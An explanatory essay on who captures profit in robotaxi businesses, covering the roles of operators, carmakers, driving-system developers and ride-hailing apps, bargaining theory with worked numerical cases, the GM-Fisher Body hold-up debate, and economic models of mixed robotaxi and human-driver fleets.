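# Who profits from robotaxis: operators, carmakers and the lesson of GM and Cruise

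## Who does what in a robotaxi business

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers. The leading American service belongs to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo provides more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, according to a Bloomberg count reported in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). The electric carmaker Tesla and several Chinese companies, such as WeRide, also run their own services. Uber is a ride-hailing platform, an app that matches riders with vehicles it may not own, and it sells rides in robotaxis that other companies developed.

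A robotaxi ride needs a car, a driving system (the software, computers and sensors that replace the human driver), a fleet operation that keeps the cars charged and clean, and a way to find riders. One company can do nearly all of this or very little of it. Many people expect companies such as Waymo, which own the driving system and also run the service, to keep most of the profit, while carmakers earn an ordinary margin on the vehicles they sell. That may well be right, but people mean several different things by it, and these are hard to tell apart without knowing who gets paid for what.

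### One fare, layer by layer

When a passenger in San Francisco pays, say, $20 for a Waymo ride, the fare goes to the operator, the company that runs the service. Part of it covers what the operator already paid for the base vehicle, which is the car as the carmaker delivers it, before the driving system is installed. Waymo has bought cars from Jaguar and the Chinese brand Zeekr. The carmaker, also called an original equipment manufacturer (OEM), earns its money when it sells the car, with perhaps a little more later from parts and repairs.

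Someone then has to install the driving system's hardware, a step known as upfitting. Waymo does this in Mesa, Arizona, with Magna, a large maker of car parts. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) described a 239,000-square-foot plant that could build tens of thousands of robotaxis a year at full capacity. After testing at the end of the line, a car bound for the Phoenix fleet can drive itself out of the building and pick up a passenger in under half an hour. In October 2026 Waymo was raising output of a new version of its Ojai model there. A contractor in Magna's place would normally charge per car, so upfitting is one-time revenue too. If a carmaker fits the hardware on its own assembly line, the price of the car includes the work.

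It is harder to say where the driving system fits. Its owner spends heavily on research years before the first ride and then keeps spending to improve it. Copying the software into one more car costs almost nothing, but each car needs its own sensors. According to *The Tectonics of Robotaxis*, an analysis by the French investment bank Natixis CIB, most developers combine cameras and radar with lidar (laser sensors) and detailed maps, at a cost that makes it harder to turn a profit, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. When the owner also runs the service, as Waymo does, there is no separate payment for the driving system. Waymo pays everyone else out of the $20 fare and keeps the remainder, which can be negative. A company that supplies its system to another operator has to set a price, which could be a sum per car, a charge per mile or a share of each fare. That choice determines whether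 its income grows with the number of cars or the number of rides.

Driverless cars also need people to help them remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff answer questions from the cars but do not drive them. A car sends a question when it meets something it cannot resolve, and its driving system can use or reject the advice. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any moment, for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is roughly 11,800 staff hours a week, or less than two minutes per ride, whereas a taxi needs a driver for the whole trip. These figures exclude customer support and depot crews.

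It is unknown how much of those two minutes the cars need. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven American developers, and all seven refused to disclose how often remote workers step in. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Half of Waymo's remote workforce is outside the United States. The senator's office treats that as a safety problem, but it presumably also reduces the cost of remote support, which is already small but which someone must pay for as long as the cars are on the road.

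Robotaxi fleets also need an owner. In ordinary ride-hailing the driver brings the car, so Uber never had to buy any. Natixis CIB compares owning a robotaxi fleet to running a car rental company. The owner pays for the cars up front, recovers the money over years from fares or from rent paid by an operator, and bears the loss when a car sits idle. The bank's analysts think lenders could finance robotaxis over their working lives, as they do aircraft and ships, but the fleets are still too small and there is no proper second-hand market for the cars. Insurance is also unsettled, because without a human driver liability moves to manufacturers and operators, and insurers lack the data to price it properly.

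Every car goes back to a depot for charging, cleaning and repair, and Waymo contracts out much of this work. The trade newsletter AV Fleet Tech names the rental company Avis as its depot partner in Dallas, and Avomo, a Spanish fleet manager, in Austin and Atlanta. In June 2026 Element, a fleet management company, agreed to provide similar services, starting in San Diego (Zulovich, 2026, *Element partners with Waymo to scale autonomous mobility*). Waymo keeps the driving system and the app under that deal, according to Fleet Auto News. A depot company earns recurring income however it charges, because the cars need cleaning and charging every day.

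Finally, an app finds the rider, sends a car and takes the payment. A platform that sells rides for someone else typically keeps a share of each fare. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in 2024 that its platform offers "high utilization" of expensive fleets, as Fortune (2024) reported. A robotaxi costs its owner money all day but earns only with a passenger on board, so an app with many riders can be worth its share of the fare.

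### Paid once, or paid with every ride

Waymo's fleet gives a rough idea of how much more revenue a robotaxi can bring its operator than its carmaker. Bloomberg's November 2026 figures of 500,000 trips a week and roughly 4,000 vehicles work out to about 125 rides per car per week, or 6,500 a year. If a car stays in service for five years, it gives about 32,500 rides. A carmaker that charged $50,000 for the car would have revenue of about $1.50 per ride. At $20 a ride, the operator would collect $650,000 in fares.

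The comparison shows who gains when the cars get busier, but not who makes a profit, because most of that $650,000 goes on costs. If the operator finds enough riders to raise the weekly figure from 125 to 150, fares over the car's life rise by $130,000, and the carmaker gets none of it. The carmaker may sell a replacement sooner if heavy use wears the car out, but it may also sell fewer cars, since a busier fleet can be smaller. Its one-time revenue is safer, though, because when riders stay away it still has its $50,000 and the fleet owner takes the loss.

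Recurring revenue, which carmakers tend to talk about as the prize, is large only if the company that earns it is hard to replace. The company that cleans the seats also earns recurring revenue, but few people expect cleaning to be the most profitable part of the business. The kind of work a company does also doesn't determine how it is paid. Depending on the contract, a carmaker could lease its cars for a fee per mile, and the owner of a driving system could sell it for a flat price.

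### Who fills each layer

The table compares four arrangements as of late 2026. The Uber column covers its arrangement with Lucid, a maker of luxury electric cars, and Nuro, a developer of driving systems. On November 24, Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* reported that the three companies had begun tests with no one on board in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that paid public rides should start there in the first quarter of 2027. According to Particle.news' *Uber Picks San Francisco for 2026 Robotaxi Launch With Lucid and Nuro*, Uber or its partners will own the cars and handle remote help, charging and cleaning.

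| Layer | Waymo | Tesla | Uber with Lucid and Nuro | WeRide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base vehicle | Jaguar, Zeekr | Tesla | Lucid | Outside carmakers, including Geely |
| Driving system | Waymo | Tesla | Nuro | WeRide |
| Upfitting | Waymo with Magna | Tesla, in its own factories | Lucid and Nuro | WeRide with its carmakers |
| Fleet ownership | Waymo | Tesla | Uber or its partners | WeRide or local partners |
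| Depots | Mostly contractors | Tesla | Uber or its partners | WeRide or local partners |
| Remote help | Waymo | Tesla | Uber or its partners | WeRide |
| App | Waymo; Uber in Austin and Atlanta | Tesla | Uber | WeRide at home; partners' apps in some markets abroad |

The WeRide column is the least certain because the company's arrangements vary by country. In Denmark, for example, it works through GreenMobility, a local shared-mobility operator (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*).

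Tesla fills every role in its column, and Natixis CIB describes it as the only company openly pursuing every layer from car design to customer service. General Motors (GM) once had something close to this, as it built the cars and owned most of Cruise, the San Francisco company that developed the driving system and ran the taxis.

GM ended Cruise's robotaxi business and took full ownership of what was left, although popular accounts say the two companies "split" in 2025. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, raise its stake from about 90% to more than 97%, and try to buy the remaining shares (GM, 2024). By February 2025 it had absorbed the company.

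### Three claims that sound alike

"Waymo will keep the profit" can mean that the owner of the driving system earns the most, because such systems are scarce. Many companies can build a decent electric car or run a depot, but very few can make a car drive itself safely through a city. If that scarcity decides who profits, Nuro should do well out of its work with Uber, although it will own neither the cars nor the app.

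It can also mean that whoever runs the fleet earns the most, where running the fleet covers both depot work and owning the cars. Depot work seems unlikely to be the most profitable part. Waymo hands it to Avis, Element and others, which suggests that Waymo doesn't expect much profit from it, though a company launching in several cities a year may simply lack the staff. Owning the cars is a more plausible source of profit, since the owner takes the risk and might expect a reward for it. But Natixis CIB finds that rental companies, which have the most experience of owning large fleets, have been slow to enter, partly because of their own hesitant move to electric cars.

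The company that controls the relationship with riders may earn the most. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, seems to take this possibility seriously. In Austin and Atlanta, riders have so far been able to get a Waymo only through Uber. Waymo (2024) announced that Uber would dispatch the cars and manage cleaning, repair and the depots, while Waymo would be responsible for the driving system and roadside assistance. According to Slashdot, Mawakana told Bloomberg in November 2026 that this had been "a little bit of a crapshoot" for riders, who could not know whether a Waymo would come, and that it was important for Waymo "to have that relationship with the rider". Waymo will open its own app in both cities in January 2028.

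Uber disputes part of this, replying that Waymo itself chose to leave out a filter for requesting a robotaxi, as Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026) reported. The filter matters because a rider who can ask for a Waymo inside Uber's app is arguably Waymo's customer already. Waymo's exclusive commitment to Uber ends in January 2028, but the current cars stay on Uber's app until at least May of that year, and Uber becomes free to bring other robotaxi companies into the two cities, an Uber spokesperson said in TTNews' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. Uber's shares fell by as much as 4.9% on the day news of the split came out, which fits the idea that an app loses value when the owner of the driving system can reach riders without it, though one day's trading is thin evidence.

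In most of its cities, Waymo owns the driving system, runs the fleet and sells rides directly to customers. If it makes a lot of money there, the profit could have come from any of these three roles, and the result won't show which. Tesla's success would be even harder to interpret, because Tesla also builds the car.

Austin and Atlanta come closer to a test, because Uber supplies the riders there and Waymo supplies the driving system. But Waymo's announcement of the deal gave no payment terms, so outsiders cannot see who earned more. Waymo has also opened its own app, so it evidently thinks direct access to riders is valuable. It can seek riders itself because it owns the driving system, while Uber, which has none, can only look for another supplier. An earlier arrangement in Phoenix, which ended in 2026, is weak evidence because it involved just over a dozen cars and, by Uber's account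 in Quartz (2026), reached the end of its contract.

The service planned by Uber, Lucid and Nuro should be more informative, because the car, the driving system and the app will come from different companies. It has no paying passengers yet, so there are no profits to compare. The roles will also not be fully separate. Uber is sourcing the Lucid cars itself and has also ordered robotaxis from the carmaker Rivian, according to Smart Cities Dive. Where Uber ends up owning the cars, it will control both the fleet and the customer relationship, so a good result for Uber would not show which of the two was profitable.

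## How bargaining decides who keeps the profit

Once Uber, Lucid and Nuro start charging for rides in San Francisco, they will have to divide the money. Each can hold out for more only if the other two would do badly without it, so the company with the most difficult technology will not necessarily get the most. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 19th century, and their work gives a fairly good idea of when a carmaker should expect an ordinary margin on its cars and when it could demand much more.

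### Splitting the gain from a deal

The standard answer to how two parties split the gains from a deal comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he imagined two people who could both gain by cooperating but had not yet agreed on terms. He assumed they were rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully aware of each other's preferences. He measured their gains against what they would get without cooperating.

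Nash then set out the conditions a reasonable agreement should meet. Two rational people would not settle for one deal if another would make both of them better off. If they would pick a deal from a long list, they should pick it again from a shorter list that still contains it. Two people in identical positions should gain equally, and the result should not depend on the units each uses to measure satisfaction. He proved that the only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains.

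When the two companies bargain over money, the rule gives an equal split of the gain. Suppose cooperation brings in G dollars more than they could make separately. If one takes x, the other gets G − x, and the product x(G − x) is largest when x is half of G. This assumes that each company values an extra dollar about the same however many it already has, which is a fair approximation for large companies.

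What a party would get by walking away is its outside option. The surplus is what the venture is worth to both parties together, after costs. For two parties A and B, the formula is:

A's share = A's outside option + ½ × (surplus − A's outside option − B's outside option)

If A's outside option improves by a dollar, A's share rises by 50 cents and B's falls by 50 cents, even though A never uses the option. This is why a buyer who is happy with a supplier still collects quotes from others.

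### The same car at three prices

In this illustrative example, which does not describe any real company, a robotaxi's lifetime fares bring its operator $150,000 after the cost of depots, remote help, sensors and everything else except the car. The car costs $45,000 to build, which leaves a surplus of $105,000. The price of the car only determines how the operator and the carmaker split that surplus.

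In Case 1 the operator could buy a rival car for $53,000, including the work of adapting its driving system to a different model, which would leave it with $150,000 − $53,000 = $97,000. The carmaker could earn $1,000 by selling the car to someone else. Without a deal they would get $98,000 in total, and with one they get $105,000, so the deal gains them only $7,000. Each takes half, or $3,500. The carmaker ends up with $1,000 + $3,500 = $4,500, which makes the price $49,500, and the operator keeps $100,500.

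In Case 2 no rival car exists, so the operator has no robotaxi without this car, and its outside option drops from $97,000 to zero. The whole surplus except the carmaker's $1,000 now depends on the deal. Each side's half of that $104,000 is $52,000, and the price almost doubles, to $98,000.

Case 3 adds a second operator who would pay up to $140,000 for the same car. The carmaker has only one car to sell, so its outside option becomes $140,000 − $45,000 = $95,000. The first operator still has no other car available. A deal between the carmaker and the first operator gains $10,000, and splitting that equally brings the price to $145,000.

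| | Case 1: rival car available | Case 2: no rival car | Case 3: no rival car, second operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | $105,000 | $105,000 | $105,000 |
| Operator's outside option | $97,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Carmaker's outside option | $1,000 | $1,000 | $95,000 |
| Gain from the deal | $7,000 | $104,000 | $10,000 |
| Each side's half | $3,500 | $52,000 | $5,000 |
| Carmaker keeps | $4,500 | $53,000 | $100,000 |
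| Operator keeps | $100,500 | $52,000 | $5,000 |
| Price of the car | $49,500 | $98,000 | $145,000 |

The carmaker's share of the surplus ranges from about 4% to about 95% depending on scarcity, even though the car and its cost stay the same. The carmaker does well when the operator cannot find another car, and best when operators also have to compete for its cars.

An operator that keeps most of the surplus on each car may still not make a profit, because the $150,000 leaves out the research that produced the driving system. *The Race for Autonomous Ride-Hailing* (Iyer and Alton, 2019) cited reports that the parent companies of Waymo and Cruise were each willing to spend up to $1 billion a year. At $100,500 a car, an operator would have to put nearly 10,000 new cars on the road every year to cover $1 billion.

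Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued in *An outside option experiment* that economists had been naive to simply add outside options to the formula, as this calculation does. A threat to leave should affect the deal only if the party would do better by leaving. The two sides would therefore start from an equal split of the whole surplus, $52,500 each, and an outside option would matter only if it were worth more than that. In Case 1 the operator's outside option is worth $97,000, so the carmaker would have to match it, and the price would be $53,000. The same reasoning gives prices of $97,500 in Case 2 and $140,000 in Case 3. In their experiment, this approach performed well against the conventional method. It would raise the carmaker's profit in Case 1 from $4,500 to $8,000, which would matter a great deal to a carmaker, but $8,000 is still less than 8% of the surplus.

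### Added value

Nash's two people bargain alone, whereas a carmaker and an operator each have competitors. Later work starts from the whole market. In strategy+business' *The Added-Value Theory of Business*, Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff defined a company's added value as the total value everyone creates when the company takes part, minus the total they would create without it. Brandenburger and Stuart (1996), in *Value-Based Business Strategy*, showed that under certain conditions a company cannot capture more than its added value. They concluded that a company must differ from its competitors in some way to have any added value.

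Brandenburger and Nalebuff illustrate added value with the glass in a laptop screen. Laptops can't be made without glass, so glass as a whole has enormous added value. But several companies make it, and a computer maker could easily replace any one of them, so the added value of one company's glass is only pennies. Carmakers are in much the same position if any decent electric car can serve as a robotaxi. A robotaxi needs a car, but that doesn't help Jaguar bargain when Waymo can also buy from Zeekr.

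In Case 1 the market is worth $105,000 with the carmaker and $97,000 without it, because the operator would buy the rival car. The carmaker's added value is therefore $8,000. It would not accept less than the $1,000 it could earn elsewhere, so the price must fall between $46,000 and $53,000. Nash's equal split puts the price in the middle of that range, and a skilled negotiator could win the carmaker at most another $3,500. In Case 2 the price could be anywhere from $46,000 to $150,000. Neither side has a substitute for the other, so scarcity does not settle the price, and patience and negotiating skill could shift a lot of money from one side to the other.

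Chatain and Zemsky (2012) combined the two ideas for a class of markets with buyers and suppliers. In these markets, a supplier's share of the surplus is its added value multiplied by its relative bargaining power. For the carmaker in Case 1, half of $8,000 is $4,000, close to the $4,500 in the table. (The rest comes from the carmaker's outside option.)

Measuring added value in practice requires deciding which competitors count. *Value Creation, Competition and Performance in Buyer-Supplier Relationships* (2011) found that, among British law firms, a firm's relevant competitors were those that shared a client with it. Law firms are not much like carmakers, but the finding makes sense for robotaxis. A carmaker whose vehicles already work with Waymo's driving system is a much more serious competitor to Jaguar than one that would first need years of engineering. By using more than one base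 vehicle, Waymo lowers each supplier's added value, whether or not that is its aim.

Case 3 also depends on the carmaker being unable to supply both operators. *Biform Games* contains a similar example, in which two firms need an input from a supplier that can serve only one of them. If the carmaker could build a second car at the same cost, the operators would have no reason to outbid each other. Each would bargain with the carmaker separately, and the price for the first operator would fall back to about $98,000.

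The calculation is more complicated with three companies. Suppose, again for illustration, that Lucid's car, Nuro's driving system and Uber's app were all irreplaceable and together produced a surplus of $105,000. Each company's added value would be the full $105,000, but they could not all have it. If a rival car then appeared that cost $8,000 more, Lucid could expect no more than $8,000, and Uber and Nuro would bargain over the rest. A second driving system of nearly the same quality would limit Nuro's share in the same way and leave most of the surplus with Uber. Uber's order from Rivian therefore looks sensible, since it gives Uber a second source of cars.

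### What makes each side scarce

An inventor can have the scarcest thing in a market for a few years and still lose out. The British company EMI brought the CAT scanner to market in the 1970s, then lost the business within a decade to competitors that were better able to make, sell and service medical machines. The economist David Teece used the case in 1986 to explain why innovators often fail to profit from their inventions. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his argument, rests on three factors. The first is how well the nature of the technology and the law protect it from copying, and Teece warns that patents work less well in practice than in theory. The second is whether the industry has settled on a dominant design. The third is who owns the complementary assets, meaning everything else a company needs to bring the invention to customers, such as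 factories, sales staff and repair services.

Some complementary assets are generic. An operator can hire a car wash, for example, because it can clean a robotaxi as well as it cleans any other car. Others are specialised to the invention, and their owners tend to take the profit if the invention is easy to copy. For a robotaxi, the driving system is the invention and the car is a complementary asset. Carmakers are therefore more likely to profit if their cars are hard to replace and driving systems are easy to copy.

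The best reason to think suitable cars are scarce is probably that robotaxis need redundant steering and braking. In an ordinary car the driver is the backup, and can push harder on the pedal if the power assistance fails. A robotaxi has no driver, so it needs a second system to take over when the first fails. A carmaker that already builds this into a production model can save an operator years of engineering, and keeps its advantage until competitors offer the same thing.

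Factory capacity is a weaker source of bargaining power for now. Waymo's fleet is roughly 4,000 cars, and an ordinary assembly plant that builds perhaps 200,000 cars a year could produce that many in about a week. Capacity would become scarce only if robotaxis needed a special production line. Carmakers have a reason to put off building one, because the industry has not settled on a dominant design and a line built around one type of sensor or cabin layout could turn out to be a mistake.

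The number of working driving systems probably matters most. If Waymo had the only one, every carmaker that wanted to supply robotaxis would have to deal with Waymo. With five or six systems of similar quality, carmakers could make the systems' owners compete for their business, and a carmaker whose car has good redundant controls might be in something like Case 3.

Permits and safety records belong to the operator or the owner of the driving system, and competitors cannot buy them quickly. A permit lets a company run driverless cars in a particular place, so an operator may have few rivals in one city and many in the next. A safety record takes millions of miles to build, and a serious crash can destroy much of its value in a day. Permits and safety records could also help a carmaker. If regulators approve a specific combination of car and driving system, or if the safety record covers only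 one model, the operator cannot replace the car without repeating some of the work.

Uber's large rider base is its main strength in bargaining with companies that have driving systems, because few apps have as many riders. Waymo, however, evidently thinks it can manage without them.

### Hold-up, and a long argument about car bodies

Everything so far assumes that the two sides bargain before spending anything. But once a company has made an investment it cannot recover elsewhere, it has a weaker bargaining position than when it signed, and its partner can use this to demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up.

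Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used the example of a printing press to explain the problem. Its owner prints for a publisher at $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying for it costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. Moving the press elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day, while a second publisher in the same place would pay at most $3,500 for the service. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its offer to just above $3,500, taking almost $2,000 a day from the owner. The owner will accept, because $3,500 still covers the running costs and leaves more than the press would earn elsewhere. Without a second publisher, as much as $3,000 a day would be at risk.

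The press owner can also take advantage of the newspaper. A newspaper that has to print tonight cannot wait for another press, so the owner can suddenly report breakdowns and ask for more money. Klein and his co-authors thought this explained why newspapers usually own their presses while book publishers usually do not. A book can wait, and a press almost anywhere in the country can print it.

Robotaxis expose both sides to the same risk, as two changes to the numbers in Case 1 show. Suppose the operator designs its sensor mounts around one car and completes its safety tests on it, so that switching to the rival would cost $83,000 instead of $53,000. The equal-split price rises from $49,500 to $64,500. Suppose instead that $10,000 of the carmaker's $45,000 cost is for tooling that is useless for any other car. Once it has paid for the tooling, it is better off building the car at any price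 above $36,000, and the equal-split price falls to $44,500. It then loses $500 on every car but would lose more by stopping production. A carmaker that expects this will not buy the tooling without some protection.

Protection can come from a detailed contract, from the fear of losing future business, or from one company owning both sides of the deal. Klein and his co-authors argued that the more money is at risk, the harder it is to write a good enough contract, and the more likely common ownership becomes. Their most famous example was GM's purchase of Fisher Body, which made car bodies.

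In their account, GM signed a ten-year contract in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher. This protected Fisher, which had to buy expensive stamping equipment, but left GM open to being overcharged. The contract therefore fixed the price at cost plus 17.6%, with limits based on what other customers paid and arbitration for disputes. Demand for closed cars then soared, and by 1924 they made up more than 65% of GM's production. GM thought it was paying too much, because Fisher was now making far more bodies with the same equipment. Fisher also refused to build its plants next to GM's. GM found this intolerable and bought the company in 1926. In later articles Klein added that the contract rewarded waste, because Fisher earned its 17.6% on every extra dollar of wages and freight.

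Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, rejected nearly all of this. Ronald Coase, who had visited GM as a student in 1932, went through the records and found that GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and bought only the remaining 40% in 1926. Fisher opened body plants in eight cities between 1922 and 1925, all close to GM plants. GM's president later testified about a dispute over the plants, but it concerned who should pay for them, and GM paid for at least one. Several of the Fisher brothers also held senior positions at GM, which would have been unlikely if they had been cheating the company. Coase concluded that "there was no holdup".

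Two other studies from the same year agreed with Coase on that point. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found that GM and Fisher Body had a relationship based on trust before the merger. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argued that GM mainly feared the Fisher brothers would leave and take their skills with them. The merger did not remove this risk. *The holdup game* (2020) records that in 1934, eight years after the merger, William du Pont described a threat by the brothers to quit together as "almost a hold up". A carmaker that buys a self-driving company runs the same risk, because the engineers can quit.

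By 2007, Coase was accusing Klein of making up the story to fit the theory, according to Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007). Klein (2007), quoted in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase*, answered that new evidence showed how Fisher had held up GM in 1922. In *Asset specificity and holdups* (2009), Klein accepted that the plants built from 1922 to 1924 were next to GM's, but argued that Fisher's refusal to build there was only the threat and that the hold-up was in what Fisher then negotiated.

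Coase is more convincing on the plants and the 60% stake. It is harder to tell whether Fisher squeezed better terms out of GM in 1922, since tough negotiation and hold-up look much alike from outside. In practical terms, Coase and Klein disagree about how far companies can rely on contracts. Coase's example was A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made frames for GM with highly specialised equipment and had a good relationship with it for decades. He found that customers often dealt with the risk of hold-up by paying for the special equipment themselves, even when it stood in the supplier's factory. A robotaxi operator could do the same with a carmaker's tooling. Klein worried that a contract that looks fair on signing can become very unfair when demand jumps, which is more likely with robotaxis than in most markets.

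### Integrated or modular

An integrated company designs the main parts of a product together and makes them itself. In a modular industry, different companies make the parts and connect them through standard interfaces, such as those between keyboards and computers. Clayton Christensen, the Harvard professor behind the theory of disruptive innovation, argued that integrated companies do best while a product is not yet good enough for its customers. Once it is more than good enough, he argued, modular suppliers take over, and profit moves to whichever part still limits performance.

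On this theory, Waymo and Tesla should have the advantage while driving systems are still improving quickly. Yet the Christensen Institute, a think tank that applies Christensen's ideas, advised Waymo in 2019 to be a supplier. Iyer and Alton based this advice not on integration but on whether self-driving technology would disrupt ride-hailing or sustain it, meaning improve the existing business. They concluded that it would sustain ride-hailing. Uber and Lyft could replace their drivers with self-driving cars and keep the rest of their business as it was, and a ride that cost passengers $2.50 to $3 a mile might cost less than $1 a mile. According to the theory, incumbents usually win when an innovation is sustaining.

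They added that a fleet with both robotaxis and human drivers would beat a fully driverless one for years. Riders would open the mixed fleet's app first because it could take them from the airport to a suburb, while a robotaxi confined to Boston could not. In their view, Waymo and Cruise would lose money for years if they fought Uber directly, and would do better to become the Microsoft of self-driving cars by selling the operating system to others, because that system was the hardest part to develop and would have the fewest suppliers.

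Seven years later, the advice about competing with Uber looks mostly wrong for Waymo, which has built a large business selling rides directly. Uber's mixed fleet did not stop riders from opening a second app. Iyer and Alton did say that a company could succeed in a direct contest if it was ready to lose money for years, as Alphabet was and GM was not. Their claim was also about long-term profit, so Waymo's trip numbers cannot disprove it.

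Their prediction of what would be scarce has held up better. Uber had its own self-driving programme in 2019 but now depends on suppliers. They expected Nuro to do best in delivery, but also thought that small developers wanting to enter ride-hailing should license their technology to others, which is close to what Nuro is doing with Uber.

The Microsoft comparison is imperfect, however, because a driving system has to be adapted to each car model, with its own sensor mounts, calibration and testing. Until that changes, the owner of a driving system cannot sell it as cheaply and widely as Microsoft sold Windows, and has good reason to stay close to a few carmakers. A standard connection between car and driving system would let operators change cars at little cost, as in Case 1, and let carmakers offer their vehicles to every developer. With few driving systems and many suitable cars, this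 would mostly help the developers, so carmakers have less to gain from a standard than they might think.

Iyer and Alton also expected price wars between ride-hailing companies. If several operators with good driving systems competed for the same riders, fares would fall, and the robotaxi in the worked example might be worth $60,000 to its operator instead of $150,000. With a rival car still available at $53,000, the carmaker's price would stay at $49,500 and its gain at $4,500. The operator's gain would fall from $100,500 to $10,500 a car, and it would still have to pay for its research out of that.

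## What economic models of robotaxi markets predict

Price wars like the one Iyer and Alton expected occur in several formal models of robotaxi markets. Each model is a game in the economist's sense, a set of equations for what every company would choose given what the others choose. The bargaining examples took the value of a robotaxi as given, but in these models it depends on how busy the car is, and therefore on which other companies serve the same riders.

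### Peaks, and why drivers still matter

People want far more rides on a Friday evening than on a Tuesday morning. A driver who stays at home on Tuesday costs Uber nothing, but an idle robotaxi still costs money.

Suppose a robotaxi costs $120 a day to own and keep ready, and each ride brings in $8 after charging and other running costs. The car breaks even at 15 rides a day. If a city has enough demand for 1,000 cars all day and 3,000 in the rush hour, the first 1,000 robotaxis might each give 25 rides and make $80 a day. A car that is busy only in the rush hour might give six rides and lose $72. Higher peak fares would help, but this car would need to bring in $20 a ride after running costs to break even. An operator without drivers has to buy cars that lose money or let riders wait, while a platform with drivers can call on them for a few hours.

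Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) assumes that robotaxis will serve a steady base of trips and leave the peaks to human drivers. It favours mixed networks for that reason, and predicts that robotaxis will hurt mainly the minority of drivers who work full time.

### Who gets the rides in the quiet hours

*On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms* (Freund, Lobel and Zhao, 2024) models a mixed fleet as a game between a platform, a robotaxi supplier and human drivers. Drivers leave if they don't get enough work. The platform needs them at peak times, so in quiet hours it has to give them some rides that an idle robotaxi could have taken.

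Freund and his co-authors compared four ways of running a robotaxi service. On an open platform, the supplier and human drivers each bring their own vehicles. The supplier can also run a service with no human drivers, the platform can lease robotaxis, or one company can own the whole chain. Only the service without human drivers avoids the risk of underused robotaxis. The open platform can do worst, because the platform decides who gets each ride while the supplier pays for the idle cars. They found no limit to how far it can fall short of a single integrated company.

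In the rush-hour example, suppose the platform passes on $8 a ride and a robotaxi gives 20 rides a day, which leaves its supplier $40 after the car's $120 daily cost. If the platform then moves six of those rides to drivers to keep them from quitting, the car earns $112 and loses $8 a day. A supplier who expects this will not provide the car. If the platform promises at least 17 rides a day, the supplier makes at least $16 and the platform can still move up to three rides to drivers. Freund and his co-authors call this promise a usage commitment, and found that it makes the open platform more efficient than either leasing or a service without drivers.

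This is much like the hold-up in the printing-press example. Waymo may face it in Austin and Atlanta, where its cars share Uber's app with human drivers. Outsiders don't know whether Uber has promised Waymo a minimum number of rides.

A platform that pays drivers more to keep them can end up with fewer drivers. *Getting Out of Your Own Way* (Castro and Frazelle, 2024) models a platform that chooses both its drivers' pay and the size of its robotaxi fleet. Higher pay gives the platform a reason to buy more robotaxis, which then take rides from the drivers.

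### One app or two

*Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) presents a different way in which Waymo's plan to open its own app in those two cities matters. It models a market with a fixed robotaxi fleet, a flexible pool of drivers and uncertain demand. The model has four versions, which differ in whether robotaxis and drivers share one dispatch platform or use separate ones, and whether the robotaxis come from a single supplier or many competing ones.

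Their results depend on density. When more people ride, there is more likely to be a car nearby, so cars spend less time driving to pickups. The online appendix of Lian and van Ryzin writes this as:

cars needed = idle cars + rides per hour × (pickup time + trip time)

pickup time = a × (idle cars)^(−r)

Here a is a constant and r measures how quickly pickups shorten as idle cars become more plentiful. Extra idle cars cut pickup time but also sit unused, so there is a best number of them. At that number, the share of time a car spends with passengers rises with demand. With r at 0.4, a value from the paper's numerical work, a fleet that carries passengers 60% of the time would do so only about 55% of the time with half the riders. Splitting a city evenly between two apps would take about 9% more cars to carry the same passengers.

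Cheaper cars can make rides more expensive if robotaxis run on a separate app. Suppose drivers can earn $30 an hour elsewhere and leave if they make less. If they have passengers 60% of the time, they must charge $50 for each hour with a passenger. If robotaxis on a separate app take half the riders, drivers have passengers only 55% of the time, and the fare has to rise to about $54. The robotaxi supplier can charge that higher fare too. Its cars are also less busy than they would be on a shared app, but it has no drivers to pay.

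| | One robotaxi supplier | Competing suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared platform | Fares fall and the supplier can keep a profit | Fares fall further and riders gain most |
| Separate platforms | Fares can rise above their level before robotaxis; the supplier gains and riders can lose | No guarantee that fares fall |

In textbook competition, suppliers earn only enough to cover their costs, so a robotaxi supplier's profit depends on having few competitors, as in the bargaining examples. The rise in fares also requires both the density effect and drivers who readily leave for other work. Lian and van Ryzin found that without the density effect, the choice of platform makes no difference and robotaxis always lower fares.

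Under this model, fares in Austin and Atlanta could rise once Waymo has its own app there, though any other robotaxi companies that Uber brings in would lower them again. The model is less useful for predicting Uber's profit, because its fares for rides with human drivers just cover what drivers need to earn, leaving no commission.

### When robotaxis lower a platform's profit

*Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Siddiq and Taylor, 2022) models the profits of two platforms that compete for both riders and drivers. Each platform sets its fares, its drivers' pay and its number of robotaxis. In the model, access to robotaxis lowers the platforms' profits if the cars are expensive and the platforms own them, or if the cars are cheap and private individuals own them.

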